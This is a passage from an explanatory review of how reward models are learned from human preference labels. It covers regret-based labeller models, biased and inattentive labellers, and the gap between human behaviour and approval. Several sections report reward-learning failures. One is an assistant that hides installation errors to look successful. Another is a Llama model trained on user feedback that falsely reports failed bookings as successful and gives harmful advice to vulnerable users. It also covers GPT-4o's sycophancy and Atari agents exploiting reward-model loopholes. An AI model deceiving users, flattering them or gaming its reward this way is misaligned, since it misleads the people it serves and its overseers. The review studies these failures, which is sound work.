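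The short-sighted labeller is biased towards the end of a clip rather than randomly wrong. In a 50-step clip, it gives 65 per cent of the weight to the last ten steps. Lee and colleagues do not single it out as harmful, but their walking tasks would hide much of the problem, because a robot that walks well at the end of a clip probably walked well at the start. In a backflip, the same labeller would give the landing much more weight than the take-off.

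### Judging decisions instead of rewards

All these labellers start from the total reward in the clip, but people may judge something else. Knox and colleagues propose that people look at how good the agent's decisions were. Their measure is regret, the reward that an agent gives up by not choosing the best actions:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

The sum covers the steps of segment σ. V*(s_t) is the highest total reward the agent could expect from state s_t onwards, and Q*(s_t, a_t) is the highest it could expect after taking action a_t there. The best action has a regret of zero. The usual model of the person compares the total rewards, R(A) − R(B). The regret model keeps the logistic function but compares regrets instead:

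P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A))

If the environment is deterministic, the regret of a segment simplifies to V*(start) − [R(σ) + V*(end)]. Unlike the total reward, R(σ), regret therefore accounts for where the agent started and ended up.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car starts in a safe position and drives towards the wall until a crash is unavoidable, but the clip ends just before the impact. In clip B, the car starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape. Clip A has a total reward of 0 and clip B has −5, so the total-reward model predicts people will choose A more than 99 per cent of the time. But A's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, while B's is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0, because a scrape was the best possible outcome from where it started. The regret model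 therefore predicts almost everyone will choose B.

To find out which model fits people better, the researchers collected 1,812 labels from 50 people on a game where a delivery van drives across a grid. Each person first learned the rewards as sums of money. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts well. A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model assigned people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 0.57.

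With smaller training sets, rewards learned with the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the total-reward model. With roughly 180 labels or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected some of the labels specifically to help the total-reward model, and without them its policy did worse than driving at random. The result therefore does not show that more data removes the total-reward model's error.

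The regret model also has a weakness, because it relies on the person recognising good decisions. Someone who doesn't know chess can see who won, but may not be able to say which of two mid-game moves was better.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but the system reads their answers as total reward. The reward model then learns the optimal advantage, which is the negative of regret at each step, plus an unknown constant. If the constant is 0, the best action scores 0 everywhere and every other action scores less, so the policy with the highest total is still the best one in the original environment. But if the constant makes the best actions score above 0, the agent may again get the highest total by avoiding the goal. The learned scores may also be wrong in a new environment. If someone moves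 the wall, crashing is as bad as before, but steering left may no longer be the best action.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

A designer can try to get people to answer the way the preference model assumes, instead of looking for a model that describes them better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The researchers taught every participant the true rewards, which let them calculate each clip's total reward and regret and check which of the two the answers followed.

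| What the researchers did | Intended basis for answers | People, influenced and control | Answers moved towards it | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each clip | Total reward | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the figure for each clip | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Total reward | 10 and 10 | Yes | No |
| Taught people to calculate it | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
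| Taught it in one game, asked about another | Total reward | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, asked about another | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| Changed only the question | Total reward | 9 and 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Changed only the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the figures is only a proof of concept, because a system that could calculate them would already know the reward. Teaching people is more practical. It made the learned reward worse in only one case. People in that case did answer by total reward, as intended, and the researchers attribute the worse result to the information that such answers leave out, including the missing constant.

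The lesson about regret did not carry over to a second game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. Participants who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. Their answers also had less room to change, because even untaught people's answers fitted regret better than the answers of the group taught to add up rewards fitted total reward.

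The easiest way to influence how people judge paths is to change the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge total reward, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage them to judge regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. In a further test, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a bad decision could turn out well. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" should have made people consider where the van ended up, but their answers shifted significantly towards judging decisions.

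The significance tests compare individual labels, not people, so groups of nine or ten people provide weaker evidence than the tests imply. The results still suggest that a designer who rewrites a question to make it clearer may change what people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two models of the person largely coincide when a language model gives a single response. The models would differ if people compared whole conversations, where a good reply can lead to a bad outcome.

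### When people cannot see what happened

OpenAI's 2017 blog post about the backflip describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a successful grasp. The labellers judged reasonably from what they saw, but the picture gave them little sense of depth. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene.

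*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses cases where a person sees only some observations of what an agent did. It assumes that the person forms a belief about what really happened and compares the rewards they expect under that belief. Let G be a trajectory's true total reward and G_obs the total that the person expects after seeing the observations. Training on the person's answers then produces a policy that maximises the average of G_obs rather than the average of G. This is true even with unlimited comparisons, because every additional answer is also based on G_obs.

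One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The person sees only a log. If an installation fails and the assistant hides the error, the log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time, and that:

- a successful installation is worth 6
- a visible failure is worth −5
- a hidden failure is worth −6, since the person doesn't know that anything needs fixing
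- not trying is worth 0.

An honest assistant earns 0.5 on average, and one that hides its errors earns 0. But if the person thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure when the log is empty, they value an empty log at −0.6, and the assistant that hides its errors appears to earn 2.7. With these numbers, hiding errors looks better unless the person thinks the chance of a hidden failure is at least 83 per cent. Lang and colleagues derived a similar threshold for their own version of the example, and agents trained in simulation switched behaviour exactly at the predicted threshold.

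Deceptive inflation is when a policy looks better because it makes people overestimate its results by more than the best policy would. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real reward to stop people from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues, who named both failures, compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan what to do next. The researchers prove that if none of the policies that look best is actually best, training will lead to at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same answers.

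If the system knew exactly what people believe when they see each log, it could allow for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. In four small tests, the ordinary method never found the best policy, while a version that knew the person's beliefs found it in three, once partly by luck because the labels left the best policy undetermined. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so people's answers can't show how much they value success in each of the two cases. In practice, a designer would also have to find out what people believe, and these beliefs can differ from person to person.

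### What people attend to, and who answers

People can also miss things that are in plain view. Merker and colleagues, whose robot carries a cup of coffee, add attention to the Bradley-Terry model by giving each feature l of a clip its own factor β:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic( Σ β_l w_l [φ_l(A) − φ_l(B)] )

Here φ_l is the clip's value for a feature, such as the agent's distance from a person, and w_l is how much the person giving the answers cares about that feature. If β_l is zero, they answer as if the feature didn't exist.

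Suppose clip A keeps the cup 3 units further from a bystander than clip B but brings it 1 unit closer to a laptop, and both distances matter equally. Someone who notices both features chooses A 88 per cent of the time, but someone who watches only the laptop chooses it 27 per cent of the time. If the reward model is built on the assumption that people notice both features, the second person's answers would be taken as evidence that they don't care about the bystander's safety, and repeating the question would only strengthen that conclusion.

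When the system has told people which feature to watch, the reward model interprets their answers using only that feature. In the user study, twelve people answered ten queries in each of two tasks under every condition. The explanations made queries easier to answer and reduced the perceived workload. However, people did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and one participant was unsure how to weigh the named feature against the others. In simulations where only one feature had been neglected, explanations helped with the first few queries, but after that the learned reward got worse. Answers about one feature alone contain no information about how to balance it against the rest. In the study, the system was also given the neglected features, which it would otherwise have to work out from demonstrations and might get wrong.

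Differences between people can look like random error. Suppose 60 per cent of people always prefer short answers and 40 per cent always prefer long ones. A single reward model is fitted as if all their choices came from one person who prefers short answers 60 per cent of the time, so it scores short answers only 0.4 higher than long ones. More labels make this figure more precise, but a policy that maximises the score still gives everyone short answers. OpenAI made a similar point in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that a single default personality can't capture every preference among its 500 million weekly users.

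People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

If labellers differ in reliability, the system can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. When two options are equally likely to be better, a label from someone who is right 90 per cent of the time provides 0.53 bits of information, more than four times the 0.12 bits from someone who is right 70 per cent of the time. But reliability is hard to measure. If the system measures it by agreement with the majority, a 40 per cent minority who prefer long answers will look careless, and asking them less often will make their view even rarer in the data.

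### What repeated training does with a bias

New queries correct the score of an overrated behaviour only if people can tell that the behaviour is bad. If they can't, their answers reinforce the mistake, and the policy moves further towards whatever looks good to them.

In the installation example, the first batch of queries might compare a visible failure with a hidden one. People prefer the log that shows no errors, so the policy learns to hide errors more often. After a few rounds, nearly all the logs being compared show no errors, and even a suspicious labeller has little evidence to judge by. A fixed dataset can contain the same bias, but repeated training also pushes the policy toward new ways of exploiting it.

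Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this kind of loop with a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers then trained the model on these ratings. The users judged conversations one at a time instead of comparing them, but the behaviour they judged still came from the latest policy.

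In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge and gave good ratings if it supported them. At first the model gave almost entirely safe advice, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage the urge.

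Even when only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice mostly to them. It could do this because it did not have to change how it treated the other 98 per cent. Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a model behaves badly with all of the vulnerable 2 per cent and with nobody else, a random check of 100 conversations has a 13 per cent chance of finding nothing.

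The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

All the users were simulated, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Real users may give weaker clues. In another setting, users enjoy the results of harmful decisions and then rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic if it applies to everyone.

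A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

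Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the model had also been trained on, so it was poorly suited to finding a bias in those ratings. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI said it would add some. The case doesn't show how much of the change in behaviour the ratings caused, since several parts of the training changed at once.

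### Answers that depend on the agent's progress

People often praise improvement. An owner may reward a puppy the first time it sits and expect it as a matter of course a month later. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argued that human feedback works this way, depending on how the learner currently behaves as well as on what it has just done. They proposed treating the feedback as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

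The formula resembles regret with its sign reversed, but here Q and V are the rewards expected under the current policy rather than the best one. People praise an action if it is better than what the agent usually does.

A trainer's rating can depend on how well the agent usually performs, which causes trouble for a system that treats ratings as a fixed reward. Suppose a robot walks at 1 metre per second. The trainer approves if it usually manages 0.5, but disapproves once it has learned to walk at 2. A reward model trained on both ratings gets contradictory scores for the same walk. Lee and colleagues say that the method from MacGlashan's group has no reward model and instead uses each piece of feedback to update the policy directly. They add that it is difficult to apply to complex tasks that need a lot of experience.

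Comparisons avoid much of the problem. A walk at 1 metre per second is better than one at 0.5 however skilled the robot is, so an old label remains correct. Answers other than a plain choice are more likely to go out of date. *B-Pref*'s skipping labeller skips a pair if neither clip is good enough for an agent at the current stage, and this standard rises as the policy improves. It could label a pair early in training but skip the same pair later.

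### An agent that influences what its reward model learns

The agent's actions also determine which evidence the reward model receives. Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether it should tidy or cook. It can tidy well enough to earn 10 points, but cooking would earn it only 4. Ann would tell it to tidy, and Ben would tell it to cook. If the reward model learns from whoever the robot asks, a robot that plans ahead will ask Ann, even if the household as a whole wants it to cook.

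Armstrong and colleagues (2020) call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward it should expect to learn. They call the process uninfluenceable if the learned reward depends only on facts the agent can't affect. The agent's actions can then reveal what people want but can't change it. In the example, deciding in advance to ask both people and average their answers would stop the robot from choosing the easier task by choosing its teacher.

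The usual training loop gives the agent less incentive to manipulate what the reward model learns, because the policy maximises the current reward model's score and doesn't plan for how later labels will change that model. But ordinary training can still teach a model to influence users' ratings when doing so raises the reward within a single conversation. In two of the settings that Williams and colleagues tested, the conversation continued after the model's first reply, so that reply could affect the user's later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful choice, which made users more likely to make that choice and, in this simulation, to be pleased with the result.

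### Does choosing close pairs make the noise worse?

Active selection often favours pairs whose winner is hard to predict, and those may also be the pairs that people judge least reliably. Whether this matters depends on the source of the errors. If a labeller presses the wrong key 10 per cent of the time on every pair, the choice of pairs doesn't change the error rate. If people answer as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, they pick the clip with the lower total reward 5 per cent of the time when the totals differ by 3, and 45 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.2. But the model already accounts for these errors, because it treats a near-even split as evidence that the totals are close.

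The danger is greater if people break ties with an irrelevant cue. Suppose a labeller chooses the longer response whenever two responses seem equally good, and length is otherwise unrelated to their choice. If one in ten randomly chosen pairs is a tie, the longer response wins 55 per cent of the time. If active selection raises the share of ties to half, it wins 75 per cent of the time. A reward model that used only length would fit a reward difference of 0.2 between the longer and shorter responses in the first case and 1.1 in the second. The policy would then learn to write longer responses because of how the system chose which pairs to show the labeller.

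In *B-Pref*, the uncertainty rules did better than random selection even though they produced more ties, which is somewhat reassuring. But the labeller in that test could call two clips equal, whereas a person who has to choose will use some other basis. Allowing ties therefore matters more with active selection. Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement also reduces the risk, because it skips pairs that every reward model rates as about equal. But if every model has learned to treat an empty log as a good sign, their predictions won't differ on it, and the system won't ask people about it.

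## Does the agent come to act as people do, or as they approve?

Even careful and honest answers describe the behaviour that people approve of, which may not be how they behave themselves. Someone who drives close to the car in front may still want a taxi driver to keep further back. An agent that matches people's shown behaviour does what they do, about as often as they do it, whereas one that matches their approved behaviour does what they choose when asked to compare. Designers normally use preference queries to learn approved behaviour. But many start from a policy that imitates people, and some ask labellers which behaviour looks more human, so the resulting agent can match a mixture of shown and approved behaviour.

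### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people want a car to copy their own driving. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of the course in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the recordings.

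The researchers scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car in front. Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. But this preference was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one of the others the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style different from their own in at least one task.

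Participants also rated how similar each style was to their own driving. In each task, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent identified the wrong one. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, but the defensiveness of the believed style correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

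The evidence from this small group is weaker than the main significance test suggests, because the test treats about 60 choices by 15 people as separate observations. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) reached a similar conclusion in another simulator. Some participants preferred a style like their own, but most preferred a passive style that adapted to the traffic. However, only 47 per cent of participants clearly noticed general differences between the styles.

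One reason for the gap between how people act and what they approve of is that a passenger has no control over the car. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was in control. Lack of skill is another reason. Bıyık and Sadigh point out that even experts have trouble operating a robot with many joints, so their demonstrations may show the limits of their control more than what they want the robot to do.

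### What training does with the difference

Suppose drivers approaching a junction brake early 30 per cent of the time and late 70 per cent of the time. When asked, they prefer early braking by one unit of reward, so under the Bradley-Terry model they choose it in 73 per cent of comparisons. A policy that imitates them perfectly starts by braking early 30 per cent of the time. Training with the usual penalty for leaving the starting policy multiplies the odds of early braking by e^(1/β). With the temperature β at 0.5, the new odds are:

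(0.3 / 0.7) × e² = 3.17

This is a probability of 3.17 / 4.17, or about 76 per cent. The agent no longer brakes as people do. It brakes early about as often as people choose early braking in comparisons, but only by coincidence. With β at 1, the figure would be 54 per cent, and with β at 0.1, over 99.9 per cent. The result also depends on how often drivers brake early. If they did so only 5 per cent of the time but approved of it just as strongly, a β of 0.5 would give 28 per cent.

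Without the penalty, the policy always brakes early, however slight the preference for it.

There is a special case in which preferences do recover behaviour. Let p(y) be the probability that a person takes action y, and suppose that the reward is its logarithm, log p(y). Add an entropy bonus of weight one, where the entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y) and is larger for a more varied policy. Training then maximises:

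E[log p(y)] + H(π) = E[log p(y) − log π(y)] = −KL(π ‖ p)

This is largest when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy takes every action exactly as often as people do.

In the braking example, the rewards would be ln 0.7 = −0.36 for late braking and ln 0.3 = −1.20 for early braking. The difference is 0.85, for which the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people prefer late braking in 70 per cent of comparisons. Learning from comparisons therefore recovers people's behaviour only if they choose between two actions in the same proportions as they take them, which Basu's participants evidently did not do.

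The bonus must also have the right weight. If the weight is 0.5 instead of 1, the policy takes actions in proportion to p², and late braking rises from 70 to 84 per cent. Replacing the entropy bonus with the usual penalty has the same effect if the starting policy imitates people perfectly and β is 1, because people's habits then count twice, once in the starting policy and once in the reward.

Xiao, Li and colleagues' *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves a more general version of this result. For any reward r, an entropy bonus of weight one makes the policy choose each response in proportion to e^r, so with two responses it gives each as often as people prefer it. The researchers call this preference matching and show that the usual penalty does not achieve it. With the original rewards in the braking example, a preference-matching agent would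 brake early 73 per cent of the time. It would reflect the variety in what people approve of, but it still wouldn't drive as they do. The researchers want preference matching only for questions of opinion or taste, since there is no reason to preserve a minority of wrong answers in arithmetic.

### Why variety usually disappears

An entropy bonus of weight one is hard to use with language models because it also encourages nonsense. Suppose a sensible response has a reward 10 points higher than each of a million meaningless ones. The policy is then about 22,000 times as likely to give the sensible response as any particular meaningless one, but there are so many meaningless ones that it gives the sensible response only about 2 per cent of the time. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters this way, it no longer produced natural text. They had to add a heavy penalty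 for responses outside a set they treated as meaningful.

This change reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29 per cent for one model and 41 per cent for another, compared with standard training. Divergence is measured as if the reward model were correct, so it cannot show whether the policies also came closer to people's preferences. A single reward model has already combined the answers of people who disagree.

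Developers may also want to remove some of the variety. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) used part of the video game Bleeding Edge in which players cross an island and leave it by one of three jump pads. They trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded play and then 100 selected runs for each pad. The agent reached a pad in 89 per cent of attempts and used all three fairly evenly. A simulated labeller then compared the agent's own runs and always preferred those that ended at one chosen pad. After training on a reward learned from these comparisons, the agent went to that pad consistently.

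Here the designers wanted a single route. But the simulated labeller also preferred the shorter of two otherwise equally good runs. If speed had been the only criterion, the reward would have been highest for whichever pad was quickest to reach, and the agent could have stopped using the other two even though nobody objected to them.

### Copying people or judging the agent

The simplest way to make an agent act like people is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. It works well while the agent stays in familiar situations, but the recordings may not show what to do after the agent's own mistakes. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step has a 63 per cent chance of leaving it at least once in 100 steps. It may then be somewhere no demonstrator went, where it is more likely to make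 another mistake.

A method called DAgger deals with this by asking a person to demonstrate the right action in the situations that the imitator reaches. Like on-policy queries, it focuses human input on what the current policy encounters, but the person must know how to perform the task. Large and varied recordings also help, because they show people making mistakes and recovering from them. When Jelley and colleagues left out the 9,875 hours of general play, the agent failed to reach a pad about 20 per cent of the time instead of about 10 per cent. The agent trained on the general recordings was often better at correcting its course after drifting.

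Adversarial imitation checks the agent's own behaviour without further human feedback. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent when the classifier misclassifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. Any recognisable departure from the demonstrator's behaviour counts against the agent, even if it is an improvement. Even a perfect imitator can therefore only perform as well as whoever it imitates, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out. Imitating agents have sometimes outperformed people, but mainly by carrying out the same actions faster and more reliably.

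Comparisons of recorded human behaviour show which people perform well. If labellers prefer the careful drivers in a collection of clips, training can favour careful driving over average driving. But if every clip shows a competent driver, the labels contain little information about an agent that swerves from side to side.

On-policy queries show the agent's swerving to a person, who can reject it. They can also reveal good behaviour that no demonstrator showed. If the agent finds a faster line through a corner and people prefer it, training makes that line more common. The agent then drives less like the demonstrators it first learned from, because other people approved of the change.

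### Answers that measure distance from a target

It is also possible to interpret preferences as information about a policy that the person has in mind. Wilson and colleagues, whose 2012 system showed experts two short runs from the same state, assumed that the expert prefers the run that looks more like what a target policy would have done. To compare two runs, their model adds up the differences between the states and between the actions at every step. For a run ξ, let d(ξ) be its average distance from the runs that the target policy would produce from the same starting state. The model then predicts:

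P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (d(B) − d(A)) / σ )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, and σ sets how often the expert makes mistakes.

Suppose the target policy walks at 1 metre per second. One clip shows a robot walking at 0.9 and the other shows it at 1.3. If the clips differ only in speed, their distances from the target policy, summed over ten steps, are 1 and 3. With σ at 1, the expert picks the slower robot with probability Φ(2), or 98 per cent, whereas a labeller who valued speed would pick the faster one.

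This interpretation can preserve variety. Suppose the target policy passes an obstacle on the left 70 per cent of the time and on the right 30 per cent of the time, and the two routes are 2 units apart. The left route's average distance from the target is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the right route's is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. An expert who answers as the model predicts prefers the left route with probability Φ(1.4 − 0.6), or 79 per cent. If the target always went left, the figure would be 98 per cent. The algorithm can therefore infer how often the target goes right from the frequency of the answers, and look for a policy with the same mixture. An agent that maximised closeness to the target as a reward would always go left.

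But simple distance is a poor measure of resemblance. A route through the middle is 1 unit from each of the others, so its average distance is 1. The model predicts that the expert would usually prefer it to the right route, even though it runs into the obstacle and the target policy never takes it.

In the experiments, a program answered queries using a target policy that the researchers had designed to be nearly optimal, and they measured success by the task's reward. Following the target was therefore almost the same as doing the task well, so the tests could not show what happens when the two conflict. They did show that answers are uninformative when two runs are about equally close to the target. In the task of driving a car out of a valley, random policies often behaved almost identically, and the system needed more than 500 random queries to match the performance it reached with 50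 chosen ones.

### Starting from imitation and improving on it

In nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. The agent then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips of its current play, up to 6,800 per game, while the recordings stayed in its training data. In most experiments, a simulated labeller compared the clips using the game's score.

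With only about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons outperformed imitation alone in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro, the agent did better than people, which even perfect imitation could not have achieved. Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent rarely finds points by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Demonstrations made the results worse in Enduro, because the expert played it relatively badly.

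Some experiments also added automatic labels, pairing the agent's early clips with clips of the expert and always marking the expert's as better. These labels rewarded the agent for resembling the expert rather than for behaviour a person had judged better. They helped in the three games that were hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where players can score heavily by tunnelling behind the wall of bricks. The expert had not done this, so the labels favoured a weaker way of playing.

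Contractors also labelled clips for some runs. Their labels gave worse results than simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the resulting reward trapped it in repetitive behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalised dying, which the game's score does not. So part of the agent's apparent failure in that game is that the researchers measured something different from what the contractors approved of.

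Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether an agent's behaviour needs continued judgement as it departs from what people do. They trained new agents from scratch using reward models from successful runs, which they no longer updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained in the usual way, because they learned to exploit loopholes in the reward models. Their predicted reward rose while their game scores fell. The researchers saw no lasting exploitation when labelling continued during training.

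A larger experiment by DeepMind used ordinary conversation and household objects. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) recorded pairs of people in a simulated playroom. One person gave instructions or asked questions, and the other carried them out or answered. The agent learned to imitate the second person. People then gave the agent instructions, and raters watched recordings of these sessions and marked moments when it moved towards or away from the goal.

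Whole episodes differed too much for people to compare easily, so the researchers treated each mark as a comparison between two moments in the same episode. If a rater marked progress between times t₁ and t₂, the reward model learned to give the situation at t₂ a higher value U than the situation at t₁. The agent's reward at each step was the change in that value, U(t + 1) − U(t). Raters made 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 five-minute episodes, some of which had only human players.

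The improved agent succeeded in 89 per cent of live interactions, about 93 per cent of people's success rate in the same role. It did better and worked faster than the agent trained only to imitate. Making the imitating agent more than twice as large did not close the gap. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, further imitation training did not improve the success rate, but training on the raters' judgements roughly doubled it.

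The researchers also repeated the process for building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitating agent and trained an improved agent, then collected 66,000 episodes with the improved agent and trained again. Each round improved performance, and after the second the agent scored higher than people did.

This agent was trained to imitate recordings of people throughout, which kept it from abandoning human behaviour entirely. But the evaluation measured success and speed, so it does not show whether the agent came to act more or less like a person. Because raters looked for immediate progress, they could also discourage behaviour that people themselves would use. For example, an agent may be less likely to take down a badly built tower if raters usually gave bad marks for removing blocks.

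### Asking which behaviour looks real

Traffic simulators are used to test self-driving cars, so the other cars in them should behave as real drivers do, even when that is not ideal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people which traffic scene was the most realistic. An existing simulator produced five versions of what might happen next in each of 500 recorded scenes. Labellers watched videos and either picked one version or said that none was realistic, in which case the original recording counted as the winner.

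The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to fine-tune the simulator. To measure realism, they compared the simulated cars with recorded ones on acceleration along the road, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). They also counted the cars that crashed or left the road. The table gives results for five goals that the simulator can steer its cars towards. Lower numbers are better in every column.

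| Goal given to the cars | Difference from recorded driving, before | After | Crashed or left the road, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | 0.359 | 0.361 | 16.5% | 15.2% |
| Reach a target speed | 0.855 | 0.732 | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| Avoid collisions | 0.569 | 0.376 | 27.1% | 5.4% |
| Stay on the road | 0.501 | 0.392 | 45.5% | 21.4% |
| Reach a set point | 0.564 | 0.734 | 38.7% | 34.1% |

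Failures fell in all five cases, but the cars' movements came closer to recorded driving in only three. When the cars had to reach a set point, they failed less often but moved less like real cars. Cao and colleagues suggest that the simulator's own steering may have outweighed the learned reward. Labellers may also have found crashes easier to notice than small differences in acceleration.

The same reward model also improved two other simulators, although it was trained on labels of the first simulator's scenes. New labels of each simulator's own scenes helped further. One simulator's difference from recorded driving fell from 1.68 to 1.17 with the first simulator's labels, and to 0.92 with its own. This supports judging the behaviour of the policy one wants to train. But each set of labels covered only behaviour from before fine-tuning, and the researchers did not try further rounds because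 collecting the data would have taken too much work.

### Simulated users and the Turing test

Developers of language models need similar stand-ins for people, since they may want to train or test an assistant on thousands of conversations. Ordinary assistant models play the user badly. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and another large model were not much better at passing as a particular user than an untrained 8-billion-parameter model. Their messages tended to be long, cautious and recognisably like an assistant's.

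The researchers trained the smaller model by a kind of Turing test. The model first imitated real users' messages, then wrote several candidate replies in a user's place. For each candidate, a language model acting as judge saw the user's earlier messages, the real reply and the candidate, and scored from 1 to 7 which of the two the person had written. A score of 7 meant that the candidate seemed much more likely to be real. For a score s, the reward was:

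(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The researchers capped the score at 5 because early versions of the model learned to seem more human to the judge than real people did. Even with the cap, the model gains by seeming slightly more human than the person it imitates, because a score of 4, which means the judge cannot tell the two apart, earns 0.5, while a score of 5 earns 0.67.

In a test with 360 people, judges saw one real and one simulated message and chose which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, judges would choose the simulated message 50 per cent of the time. For chat messages, they chose it 57 per cent of the time when the model had been trained with the Turing reward, with a margin of error of 5 points. The rate was 49 per cent for a version that had only imitated messages and 50 per cent for one rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. The 57 per cent result suggests that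 the model had learned what people expect a human to sound like, although Wang and colleagues treat a higher rate as better. On Reddit comments, the rates were 50 per cent for the Turing reward, 41 per cent for imitation and 52 per cent for matching the content, so the Turing reward improved on imitation but had no clear advantage over matching the content.

A test of single messages also cannot detect lost variety. If a user replies "thanks" 60 per cent of the time and "ok" 40 per cent, a simulator that always replies "thanks" would seem natural in any one conversation. A better measure is the average log probability that the simulator gives to the person's actual replies, which is highest when it gives each reply its true frequency. This simulator would get the worst possible score because it gives "ok" a probability of zero. Wang and colleagues tried a reward based on log probability,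 and it did worse than their other two according to the judge, but the judge was not measuring variety.

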